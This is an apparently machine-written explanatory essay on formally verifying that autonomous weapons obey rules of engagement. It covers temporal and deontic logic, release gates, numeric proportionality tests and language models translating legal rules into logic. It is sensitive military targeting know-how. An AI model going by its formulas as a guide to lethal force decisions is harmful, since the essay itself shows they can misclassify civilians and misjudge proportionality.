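# Formal verification of autonomous weapons against rules of engagement

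## What would it mean to prove that a weapon follows its rules of engagement?

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a military authority that set out when, where and how its units may use force. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, meets a written requirement in every case covered by stated assumptions. Researchers have applied it to software for pilotless aircraft, ground rovers and a robotic arm on a satellite. Engineers might also apply it to weapons that pick their own targets. They would write the ROE as the requirement, then prove that the software can never fire the weapon outside them. The value of such a proof depends on which part of the weapon it covers and what the engineers assumed about the rest.

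### Orders, and the law around them

Nations generally classify the rules of engagement (ROE) for real operations, so public work on the subject relies on a training text. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a menu of model rules that any country can adapt. Many of the rules have blanks. Rule 30A, for instance, permits attacks on declared hostile forces and other military objectives within an area the drafter must specify. Either national authorities or the governing body of an organisation such as the UN approves the finished set. Lower-level commanders may tighten the rules but may not authorise their forces to exceed them. Some countries treat ROE as binding commands, others as guidance.

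The law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. ROE must comply with this law and are often stricter. For example, the law tolerates some expected civilian harm, but a commander may forbid any attack in which collateral damage is foreseeable. A weapon can therefore break its ROE without breaking the law. If the ROE are badly drafted, it can also break the law while following them, and a proof that it complies with the ROE would not reveal the mistake.

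ROE also change during a mission. In a worked example from Cole and colleagues, a naval force is enforcing UN sanctions when a neighbouring state's warships begin to harass it. The commander requests permission to use force against the interference and to enter the neighbour's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling. Headquarters grants the use of force but refuses entry because the UN Secretary-General is pursuing diplomacy. Ships from different countries in one force may also sail under different ROE. A proof for one set of rules carries over to another only if it treated the part that differs, such as the boundary of an area, as a variable that could take any value.

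The handbook's rules are permissions, prohibitions and restrictions, and its model cards for soldiers add duties, such as caring for the wounded. The handbook treats any measure that the ROE do not address as unauthorised, except self-defence, so a force needs explicit permission for most of what it does. Prohibitions then make exceptions to those permissions. Many of the duties come from the law of war, which requires action as well as restraint. Some of these rules are much easier to translate into logic than others.

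### A disputed definition

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives a very similar definition. It explains that after a person activates the weapon, sensor readings trigger the use of force when they fit a generalised "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A drone that only navigates by itself does not meet this definition, but landmines do, as do some of the close-in systems that navies and armies use against incoming missiles, so autonomous weapons are not new.

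In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the "standard view", which the US Department of Defense shares, and argue that it is too broad for most purposes. Read literally, it could include a chatbot that picks out social media users and posts propaganda at them. Narrower definitions also have problems. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Other scholars require an autonomous weapon to change its own internal states, and perhaps its own rules of operation. Lundgren and Wood object that this settles the legal debate in advance, since a weapon that rewrites its rules in the field could hardly pass a legal review. Such rewriting would also invalidate most proofs, because a proof about one program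 does not carry over to the program that replaces it. The broad definition seems adequate for verification, and it usefully includes weapons simple enough to prove things about.

Diplomats have been arguing over the wording too. A UN expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under that text, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person set the parameters of the target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* sets out an objection to the word "lethal", which is that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not a characteristic of it. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a defining text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference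 falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the review conference that November still produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty, because the United States and Russia opposed one.

Under all of these definitions, saying that a weapon "follows" its ROE means that its behaviour stays within them, not that the weapon itself is responsible for obeying them. US policy, in Directive 3000.09, puts that responsibility on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon, as the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* explains.

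### Five rules for a patrol drone

In a hypothetical example, an armed drone patrols a stretch of territory and may fire only if five conditions hold. Each condition closely resembles one of the model rules of Cole and colleagues.

| The drone may fire only | Closest model in the handbook | Information the drone needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. inside its assigned area | Rule 30A, attack permitted within a specified area | Positions of drone and target, map of the area |
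| 2. at an identified permitted target | Rule 30A's list of hostile forces; series 31, required means of identification | What the target is, list of permitted targets |
| 3. away from protected sites | Rule 30C, attack on specified property prohibited | Position of the target, list of sites, safe distance |
| 4. with valid human authorisation | Rules that a named commander holds back until giving approval | The commander's message, the time |
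| 5. if the target has not surrendered | "Do not attack those who surrender", from the soldier's card | What the people at the target are doing |

Under the handbook, a commander may authorise the use of a rule case by case, or for a set period, area or mission. If a person approved every shot, the drone would not be an autonomous weapon. So suppose the commander authorises the drone to fire for a stated period, can withdraw the authorisation at any moment, and lets the software choose individual targets.

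Real ROE are more complicated than the five rules in this example. The handbook's model targeting checklist has eleven steps. One is a check against a no-strike list, which resembles the rule on protected sites. Another is to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, which none of the five rules covers. The example also leaves out self-defence and every positive duty. Its rules only limit firing, so a drone that never fires would comply with all of them.

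### One engagement, stage by stage

Suppose the drone's cameras pick up a vehicle on a road. The cameras provide only light and heat readings. They are part of the perception system, the sensors and software (often neural networks) that identify what is in the scene. The software turns the readings into a statement such as "armoured vehicle, 92 per cent confidence, at this grid position". The decision program combines that statement with the map and the mission, and chooses whether to ignore the vehicle, follow it or request a shot.

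The release gate is the component that checks each request to fire against the rules and permits or blocks it. If all five conditions hold, the gate passes the command on and the weapon fires. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) recommends something similar for autonomous systems in general, which is to pair each machine-learning component with a "governor" that keeps its output within safe limits. The governor must be able to stop a bad output from reaching the rest of the system, and so must a release gate. If the decision program has another route to the trigger, verifying the gate does little to ensure that the weapon follows the rules.

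Proving the gate correct guards against faults in the decision program, but not against perception errors or events after launch. If a fault in the decision program produces a request to fire outside the assigned area, a correct gate blocks it. If the perception system labels an ambulance with mud over its markings as a troop carrier, a correct gate allows the shot, because the inputs it received satisfy the rules. If the target vehicle's crew climb out with their hands up while the missile is already in the air, no check before release can help.

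### What goes into a proof

A proof starts from a mathematical model of the program and whatever it interacts with. It also needs a specification, which is the requirement written in a formal language, and a list of assumptions about everything the model leaves out. The proof shows that the model meets the specification in every case the assumptions allow.

For example, a simplified release gate might have five yes-or-no inputs, one for each rule, and one output, either "release" or "block". The specification is that the output is never "release" unless all five inputs are "yes". The inputs can combine in $2^5 = 32$ ways. The specification requires "block" in 31 of them and allows "release" in the other. A person can check all 32 cases by hand, and if the gate's output meets the specification in every case, that is a complete proof about this model.

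It is also a rather weak one, because the model does not include time. Suppose the gate reads the authorisation, takes a tenth of a second to run the other four checks, and then releases the weapon. If the commander withdraws the authorisation in that time, the drone fires without it, even though each check gave the right answer when the gate made it. The table of 32 cases cannot show this failure, but a model that includes time can. The engineers then have to either change the program, for instance by preventing a withdrawal from taking effect between the final check and the release, or change the specification to allow a short delay, which is a decision for the people who write the ROE.

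Better models do not remove the assumptions. The proof about the gate assumes that an input is "yes" only when the matching fact is true: that the target really is inside the area and is a permitted one. Luckcuck notes that proofs of decision-making software in general also assume that the sensors are correct. So the result always has the form "if the model matches the program, and the inputs match the world, then every release obeys the five rules", and someone has to establish both conditions by other means.

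Software engineers distinguish between verification, which is checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation, which is checking whether it is the right product for its purpose. A drone that meets a specification containing the wrong coordinates for a hospital passes verification but should fail validation.

### How testing differs

Testing runs the system, or a simulation of it, on a sample of cases. Suppose the gate's software reads 40 yes-or-no signals instead of five. They combine in about 1.1 trillion ways, and trying each combination once would take roughly 35 years at a thousand tests a second. A proof can cover every combination without trying each one. If the structure of the code guarantees that "release" requires all five rule inputs to be "yes", then no combination of values for the other 35 signals can cause a violation.

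After 10,000 test engagements without a violation, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true violation rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided that the tests were independent and that real engagements resemble them. An enemy who looks for untested cases makes that resemblance doubtful. The ICRC argues that users of an autonomous weapon must make sure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. Testing a sample of cases cannot establish that every possible strike will be lawful, and a proof could do so only for the parts of the law that someone has managed to write into a specification.

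A field trial involves the real camera and real dust, so it can show that an assumption a proof relies on is false. Simulations can also be surprisingly useful. Luckcuck cites a study of a field-tested robot in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs. It makes sense to use both testing and proof, since each finds faults that the other can miss.

### Model checking, theorem proving and runtime monitors

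Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a model for violations of the specification. If the search finds one, the tool produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in the violation. For example, the gate reads a valid authorisation, the commander withdraws it, and the weapon then fires. Luckcuck describes how Webster and colleagues used model checking to compare the decisions of software that controls a pilotless aircraft with the UK's Rules of the Air for human pilots. This is probably the closest civilian parallel to checking a weapon against ROE. The main weakness of model checking is that the number of states can grow so quickly as engineers add detail to the model that the search becomes impractical.

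In theorem proving, a person and a software tool build a logical derivation of the specification from the model. This method can handle infinitely many states, which matters for quantities such as position and speed. Mitsch and colleagues, whose work Luckcuck also describes, used it to prove that a ground rover keeps a sufficient distance from fixed and moving obstacles, a requirement similar to keeping fire away from a protected site. The tool completed 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically, and the rest took human guidance. Learning to provide that guidance is harder than learning to run a model checker.

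A runtime monitor is software that watches a system while it operates and reacts when a stated condition fails. It can log the failure, alert a person or block the action, so a release gate is in effect a monitor that controls the trigger. Monitors are useful because the world may differ from the model engineers used at design time, a problem Luckcuck calls the "reality gap". For example, if the drone's reported position suddenly jumps by ten kilometres, a monitor can lock the weapon, since the rule about the assigned area depends on knowing where the drone is. A monitor is usually much simpler than the system it watches, and engineers can often verify it separately. But its checks are reliable only if the data it receives are accurate. If the perception system labels the muddy ambulance a troop carrier and the monitor has no other source of information, the monitor will apply the rules as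 if the ambulance were a troop carrier.

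## Which rules of engagement can be written as logic?

The patrol drone's five rules all limit the same event, the firing of a weapon, so one formula can express them together:

$$\Box\,(\text{Release} \to \text{InArea} \wedge \text{Identified} \wedge \neg\text{NearProtected} \wedge \text{Authorised} \wedge \neg\text{Surrendered})$$

Each word in the formula is a predicate, a yes-or-no statement about the situation at a given moment. *Release* is true when the weapon fires, and the other five correspond to the drone's five rules, in order. ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", so *NearProtected* and *Surrendered* must be false for a shot to comply. The arrow means "if ... then", and the whole statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

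The box, □, means "always". It comes from temporal logic, which represents a mission as a series of states, like the frames of a film. The box requires the statement in brackets to be true in every state. The formula therefore means that whenever the weapon fires, all five conditions hold at that moment. A shot just after the commander withdraws the authorisation violates the formula. Drafters who want to tolerate a short delay have to write a weaker condition, for example that the authorisation was in force at some point in the previous 0.2 seconds.

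Other temporal operators cover rules about order and deadlines. A ban on firing after a withdrawal, until the commander authorises fire again, looks like this:

$$\Box\,(\text{Withdrawn} \to (\neg\text{Release}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{Reauthorised}))$$

The W is a "weak until": the drone must hold fire until the new authorisation arrives, and for the rest of the mission if it never does. Positive duties need the diamond, ◇, which means "now or at some later point". A duty to report wounded people within five minutes becomes

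$$\Box\,(\text{WoundedSeen} \to \Diamond_{\le 5\,\text{min}}\,\text{Reported})$$

Without the deadline, nobody could identify when the drone broke the rule, because the report might still come. A drone that never fires satisfies the first formula but can still break this rule.

Few military lawyers read temporal logic. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends FRET, a NASA tool that turns restricted English into formulas. The user fills in fixed fields for the component, condition, timing and required response, and the tool looks up the matching template. A sentence beginning "The gate shall always satisfy" would produce the drone's formula.

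The extended tool also accepts probabilities, such as "with probability > 0.99", which may appeal to drafters specifying a weapon with unreliable sensors. Mavridou and colleagues warn that a requirement's meaning depends on where the probability appears in the sentence. Suppose a drone fires on one mission in 200, and every shot it fires breaks the rules. The requirement "with probability at least 0.99, a mission contains no violation" is true because 99.5 per cent of missions contain no shots. Drafters should attach the probability to shots rather than missions.

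### Permissions, duties and exceptions

Temporal logic describes what happens, while deontic logic describes what ought to happen, using operators for obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F, for "forbidden"). Forbidding an action is the same as obliging someone not to do it. In many textbook versions, an action is permitted if it is not forbidden. Under the *Sanremo Handbook*, however, a force needs explicit permission for most actions, so a faithful translation has to forbid firing by default and state each permission as an exception.

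Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use a version of deontic logic built for exceptions. "Defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion can give way to a stronger rule. Each rule has a list of conditions and one conclusion, and a separate ranking settles which rule prevails when two of them clash. For the drone, with self-defence added, the rules might be:

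| Rule | Conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | none | F Release |
| r2 | InArea, Identified, Authorised | P Release |
| r3 | NearProtected | F Release |
| r4 | Surrendered | F Release |
| r5 | TargetAttackingOwnForces | P Release |

The ranking would put r2 and r5 above r1, r3 above r2, and r4 above both r2 and r5. It would be easy to leave out r1, but without it no rule would forbid an unauthorised shot at a target far from any protected site. Horner and colleagues give a civilian example of the same gap, in which a translation listed when a telecoms company may close a complaint but omitted the duty to keep it open otherwise.

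Suppose a rocket launcher 300 metres from a hospital fires on a convoy from the drone's own side, and the safe distance is 500 metres. Rule r5 permits the shot and r3 forbids it. In this logic, a program can reach a conclusion only if a rule supports it and every rule for the opposite conclusion either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger rule. The ranking above does not rank r3 against r5, so the program can derive neither a permission nor a prohibition. The people who write the ROE have to decide which rule is stronger. They can probably let self-defence override the 500 metres if the commander added that distance as a margin, though the shot would still have to be proportionate. They cannot let it override r4, because the ban on attacking people who have surrendered comes from the law of war.

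Once the ranking is complete, engineers can translate the result back into an ordinary temporal formula that includes the clause "or the target is attacking own forces". So deontic logic adds little to what a model checker can already handle. But it keeps the rules in the same form as the written orders, with each exception on its own line. This makes the rules easier for a lawyer to compare with the orders and easier to change during a mission.

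Prohibitions on firing cannot conflict with each other, since a drone that holds its fire obeys them all. Conflicts arise only when the rules also require the drone to act. If a drone is ordered to "defend the convoy" and "never fire within 500 metres of a hospital", there may be situations in which every available action breaks one of the orders. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey that includes the roboticist Ronald Arkin's constraints for armed robots, reports that an early rule-checking program based on formal logic struggled with even simple contradictions. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) constructs scenarios, the first involving contradictory goals, in which a machine provably cannot meet the standards claimed for it. A human soldier could not satisfy contradictory orders either, so the limit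 is in the orders as much as in the machine. Formal tools can find many such contradictions before the mission starts.

### Which rules translate well

Some predicates in the five-rule formula are more precise than others. *NearProtected* compares the target's distance from each listed site with a fixed number. If the target's position could be wrong by 15 metres, the engineers can check for 515 metres instead of 500. The formula includes *Surrendered* but doesn't define what counts as surrendering, so someone has to write that definition or leave it to the perception system.

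| Part of the ROE | What the formula needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Areas and safe distances | Coordinates and lengths | Errors in position |
| Times and authorisations | A clock, a log of the commander's messages | Delays and lost messages |
| Permitted targets | A list of target types | How much evidence is enough |
| Surrender | A list of recognised signs | Signs that are missing from the list |
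| Hostile intent | Measurable indicators | Whether they reveal anyone's intent |
| Feasible precautions | A list of alternatives | Which of them are practical today |
| Excessive civilian harm | Numbers for harm, advantage and the limit | What the numbers mean, who sets the limit |

Drafters can freely choose most of the rules at the top. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes the US Law of War Manual, which describes ROE as reflecting "legal, policy, and operational considerations". A commander who sets a boundary for policy reasons can make it as precise as the software requires. The vague terms tend to come from the law, and a commander cannot make them precise just by choosing a number.

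Hostile intent, roughly the sign that someone is about to attack, can only partly be written as logic. Drafters could replace it with indicators: an aircraft is approaching, descending and ignoring radio calls. A program can check all three, but an airliner coming in to land with a broken radio would also match them. A proof that the drone fires only when the indicators are present would be valid, but it would not show that the drone fires only at aircraft with hostile intent.

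A commander can sometimes avoid a vague legal test by adopting a stricter rule. For example, instead of requiring a judgment about whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, the rule could be "Do not attack if any person without a weapon is within 200 metres", which needs only a distance and a reliable detector. Engineers can write this condition as logic, but it rules out some lawful attacks. It is also incomplete, because the detector cannot see people inside buildings.

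### What traffic law shows

Road traffic is the best-developed comparison, because researchers have spent more than a decade turning its rules into logic for self-driving cars. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys this work. Maierhofer and colleagues translated German motorway rules, and later intersection rules, into a temporal logic with time limits. Rizaldi and colleagues wrote several traffic rules in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and used it to verify rules such as keeping a safe distance. Some researchers use a logic that also measures the margin by which a rule is met. If a rule required targets to be at least 500 metres from a hospital, a target 620 metres away would meet it by 120 metres.

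Some vague words have turned out to be translatable. German law requires drivers to keep a distance "large enough" to stop safely if the car ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a project on language models that choose driving manoeuvres, uses a formula for this from earlier research. Rearranged, it is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2a_{\text{lead}}} + v\,t$$

where $v$ and $v_{\text{lead}}$ are the speeds of the two cars, $a$ and $a_{\text{lead}}$ are how hard each can brake, and $t$ is the reaction time of the car behind. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, the safe distance is 9 metres. If the car ahead can brake at 10, it rises to about 20 metres. Someone still has to choose the assumptions, but the law supplies a physical purpose, stopping without a collision, against which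 other people can test the choice. "Excessive" civilian harm has no such physical test.

Traffic rules conflict as well. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank the rules so that a car that cannot obey two of them breaks the less important one, for example by crossing a line to avoid hitting someone. A similar ranking could settle the case of the convoy and the hospital. But ranking rules in advance is harder in war, because the importance of a target can change within a mission.

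Traffic law is also easier to formalize than ROE because it is public, fairly stable and explained by many court decisions. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) work with twenty rules that German courts derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. Few courts interpret ROE, which are also less public and less stable. Even so, Manas and colleagues call encoding a whole traffic code "arduous" and note that researchers often start with a subset.

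### Putting numbers on proportionality

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) is the most direct attempt to write the hard rules as formulas. It sketches a hypothetical targeting system that follows the steps a commander takes, from setting goals to assessing the damage. Machine-learning components predict what each possible attack would do, and explicit formulas then apply the legal tests from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war. Each possible attack $D$ gets two numbers, its military advantage $MA$ and its incidental harm to civilians $IH$.

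The first test concerns the choice of target. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Kwik and colleagues write, for every pair of attacks $D_x$ and $D_y$:

$$\text{if } MA_x \approx MA_y \,\wedge\, IH_x < IH_y \text{ then select } D_x \text{ else select } D_y$$

The formula works when the advantages are similar and one attack does less harm, but it fails when the advantages differ. Suppose attack 1 has an advantage of 10 and attack 2 an advantage of 4. The condition is false whichever attack is $D_x$, so the formula selects the other one. Since the formula applies to every pair in both orders, it gives contradictory instructions. The problem seems to be the "else" branch. The treaty rule applies only when the advantages are similar, so a better version would reject $D_y$ if some $D_x$ has a similar advantage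 and does less harm, and otherwise do nothing.

Even the repaired version depends on what "similar" means. Suppose two advantages are similar if they differ by at most 1, and three possible attacks have advantages of 10, 9 and 8 and harms of 5, 4 and 3, respectively. The second attack rules out the first because it does less harm for a similar advantage, and the third rules out the second for the same reason. The commander is left with an advantage of 8, which is not similar to 10. A longer chain of such attacks could leave the commander with almost no advantage.

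The second formula is for proportionality:

$$\frac{IH}{MA} \le p$$

Under one formula, an attack is legal if and only if its harm divided by its advantage is no more than a threshold $p$. With $p = 0.25$, an attack with an advantage of 8 may cause harm of up to 2. The formula sets no ceiling on harm, so an advantage of 800 would justify harm of 200. It also uses expected values, which can hide rare disasters. A certain loss of 2 lives and a 1 per cent chance of losing 200 both count as an expected loss of 2.

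The third formula, for the duty to minimise civilian harm, selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose one attack has a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10 (a ratio of 0.2), and another has a harm of 1 and an advantage of 4 (0.25). The formula selects the first, which does twice the harm. That may be lawful. Kwik and colleagues point out that a commander may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. But the formula makes the same choice even when an advantage of 4 would be enough. It would also select an attack with a harm of 20 and an advantage of 101 over one with a harm of 1 and an advantage of 5.

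A version closer to the duty would start from what the commander needs. Kwik and colleagues already represent the commander's goals as minimum levels of advantage, so the system could discard every attack below the minimum $m$, discard the disproportionate ones, and choose the least harmful of the rest:

$$\text{minimise } IH \quad\text{subject to}\quad MA \ge m \ \text{ and }\ IH \le p \cdot MA$$

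If $m$ is 4, this selects the attack with a harm of 1. If $m$ is 8, it selects the attack with a harm of 2, because the smaller attack would not achieve the goal.

The original formulas can also conflict. In the proposed system, an attack must pass every test. Suppose one attack has a harm of 5 and an advantage of 10, another has a harm of 4.8 and an advantage of 9, and the two advantages count as similar. Only the second attack passes the target-choice test, because it does less harm, and only the first passes the minimisation test, because its ratio of harm to advantage is lower (0.50 rather than 0.53). The system would therefore reject both attacks, even though both may be lawful.

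These errors are fixable, and the position paper itself calls for formal and legal checks of its tests. The errors are also a fairly good argument for writing rules as logic. "Minimise harm" and "choose the less harmful target" sound compatible in ordinary prose, but writing them as formulas exposed a case where they are not. An automatic solver could find such cases in seconds.

Obtaining the numbers is harder. Kwik and colleagues suggest having human annotators score many possible outcomes for values such as military advantage and civilian lives, then using a machine-learning model to predict the scores of new outcomes. A ratio of such scores depends on how the annotators set up their scale. An attack with harm 1 and advantage 2 has a ratio of 0.5 and fails if $p$ is 0.4. If the annotators had started the advantage scale one point higher, the same attack would have a ratio of 0.33 and pass.

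Kwik and colleagues do not say who would set $p$. A government could fix it in the ROE, which would make it consistent and give the public someone to hold responsible, but one number would have to cover very different operations. A commander could set it for each mission with legal advice. If neither does, an engineer will have to enter some value to make the software run, and the annotators will influence the result through their scoring. Setting $p$ amounts to deciding how much civilian harm a unit of military advantage is worth, and it seems wrong to leave that decision to people who have no authority over the use of force.

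### Can a formula replace the judgment?

The philosopher Peter Asaro and the roboticist Noel Sharkey are among the best-known critics of this approach. Sharkey objects, largely on practical grounds, that there is no known way to measure disproportionate suffering, so a machine has nothing to calculate. Nallur similarly wrote in 2020 that no known "ethical governor" could make the inferences needed to assess proportionality. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) makes the milder claim that weighing a threat against the risks of a response depends on the situation and usually involves human control.

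Asaro objects mainly on principle. He thinks the law of war applies to human beings and requires them to weigh the reasons for killing, so a machine that applied a formula would not be making the judgment the law requires, even if it reached the same answer. Better sensors and formulas would therefore not resolve his objection.

It is unsettled whether the law requires human judgment. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe two readings. On the first, the law regulates effects, and armed forces may use any mix of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. On the second, the law also requires people to make certain evaluations. They find no general answer in the law about how much human involvement it requires. The objection of principle has legal force only on the second reading, while the practical objection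 matters on both.

Defenders reply that commanders already work with thresholds and checklists. Armed forces estimate collateral damage by set procedures, and Kwik and colleagues reproduce two published flowcharts that take a commander through the legal tests in order. The *Sanremo Handbook* also has a targeting checklist. They argue that if a procedure can guide a tired officer, a program can follow it too, and more consistently.

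This reply is right about the structure of the decision but weaker on its content. An officer can follow a checklist to know when to ask whether the harm would be excessive, but must still judge the answer. Kwik and colleagues concede that human commanders do not quantify advantage or harm, and that lawyers often describe these assessments as subjective. An officer can also notice that the checklist does not fit the case, while a fixed formula provides no such check.

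As a middle position, people can make the judgment in advance and use logic to enforce the result. A commander studies an area, concludes that attacks on armoured vehicles there tonight would not cause excessive harm, and writes limits on area, time and target type that keep the conclusion valid. The formula then contains only these limits, not a proportionality test. This seems the most defensible use of formal rules, but it works only while the commander's picture of the area stays accurate. Boulanin and colleagues list as an open question how far ahead, and from how far away, people may make these evaluations. The acceptable lead time might be hours for a ship alone at sea, but minutes for a road that refugees could start using at any time.

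*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a more ambitious system that would execute ROE, targeting directives and the commander's intent as machine-run clauses reviewed by a legal officer. For some classes of attack, force would need separate "allow" verdicts from the legal checks of several designated officers, so that one compromised component could not authorise it. This adds conditions joined by "and", which is easy to verify. The proposal also describes the clauses as applying the commander's judgment to each engagement at machine speed. That is true of a boundary or a time limit, but for proportionality it assumes an answer to the question that Asaro and the defenders disagree about.

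### Language models as translators

Writing rules in logic by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder encodes four or five pages of law a day. ROE can change overnight, so using a language model to translate them is tempting.

Published error rates on legal text are high, though most come from models that are no longer the best. Horner and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on an Australian telecoms code. The models labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly every time, but their best configurations reproduced only 69 per cent of the experts' rules in full. Zin and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the twenty German road-marking rules, and it got 55 to 75 per cent right, depending on the method. Some of its mistakes would be serious in ROE. It confused "and" with "or", turned "until" into a permanent ban, and did not consistently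 rank conflicting rules. It also tended to turn vague terms into predicates such as "safe distance" without saying what distance is safe.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a way to catch translation errors without a reference translation. A model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. On 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 produced matching formulas 45 to 67 per cent of the time, and repair procedures raised the best results to around 90 per cent. Mismatches did not always mean bad translations. When one of the researchers checked 25 of Claude's formulas by hand, 21 were faithful and the other four had minor errors.

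Exceptions were among the hardest cases. The model sometimes restated an exception as a positive rule when translating back to English, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning. The method also misses omissions that carry through every translation. If the first translation drops "unless the target has surrendered", the English version will lack it too, and the two formulas will match. Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using the output in safety-critical applications, including autonomous systems, without review by an independent expert.

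Research on ordinary engineering requirements has produced similar results. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed temporal formulas 93.7 per cent of the time but captured the intended meaning in only 27.8 per cent of cases. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success falls as formulas become larger and their temporal operators more deeply nested. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models handled most requirements well but kept failing on a few. In one of these, only the person who started a call could talk and the others could only listen, and the models often translated just one of the two conditions. A rule of engagement such as "Only the named commander may authorise fire, and other officers may only withdraw it" has the same structure.

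Newer models are probably much better. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) compared models' translations of mathematical statements into the language of the proof assistant Lean. An automatic judge accepted 21 per cent of GPT-5.2's one-shot translations, but 83 per cent of those from each of two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Other models reviewed the later models' 54 rejected translations and found real errors in only four. If legal translation has improved as much, the error rates above are out of date.

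Legal rules, however, may lack the single intended meaning that mathematical statements usually have. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had two annotators judge whether a contract clause strictly implies a given statement, contradicts it, or does neither. The annotators disagreed on 19 per cent of the cases, mostly about whether an inference needed an unstated assumption. The best model's translations into logic led a solver to the wrong answer in 25.5 per cent of cases. Experts differ even more when they write the logic themselves. In an experiment described by Horner and colleagues, three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of Australian copyright law, and only about 3 per cent of their rules matched in meaning. After they agreed on a shared vocabulary, the figure rose to between 26 and 53 per cent. A better model cannot remove this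 kind of disagreement, because there is no single correct translation.

Translations of rules of engagement (ROE) into logic are hard to grade. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, points out that researchers usually compare a legal program's answers with those of someone who has read the same text, so a program can score well by sharing that person's misreading. Bae instead used records of whether Korean companies had counted as small or medium-sized businesses, covering 10,901 company-years. ROE have no such public records. The nearest substitute might be to describe a few hundred engagements, have several legal officers judge each one before they see the formula, and compare their answers with the formula's. Where the officers disagree with each other, the commander should clarify the order before anyone tries to translate it.

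## How does a program that checks each shot against the rules work?

Once the rules are in logical form, a release gate must check every proposed shot against them. The best-known design is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan demonstrated in simulation at Georgia Tech in 2009. It is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally regard the ethical governor as the first program to reason explicitly about ethics. Communications of the ACM reported that the US Army Research Office funded the project with a three-year, $300,000 grant.

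*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the governor as a "bolt-on component" between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software proposes an attack, the governor allows it, blocks it, or changes the weapon or firing position.

### From sensor data to a decision

The perception system gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty score. Mission planners set a minimum score in advance. The robot is not allowed to attack a target that scores below the minimum, though it can manoeuvre to get a better look.

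The governor then combines the target's class with maps, mission data and the proposed attack to produce true-or-false assertions, such as "target within kill zone" or "target near a medical facility". It recomputes them each time the robot proposes an action.

The program keeps its rules in two memories. Long-term memory holds prohibitions from the law of war, and changing them requires two separate permissions. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which may be prohibitions or obligations. The record for each rule contains its English text, its origin, a logical condition and a flag that switches it on or off.

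Arkin and colleagues present the decision as an algorithm, which amounts to this formula:

$$\Box\,(\text{Release} \to \text{Discriminated} \wedge \neg F_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg F_m \wedge (O_1 \vee \dots \vee O_n) \wedge \text{Proportionate})$$

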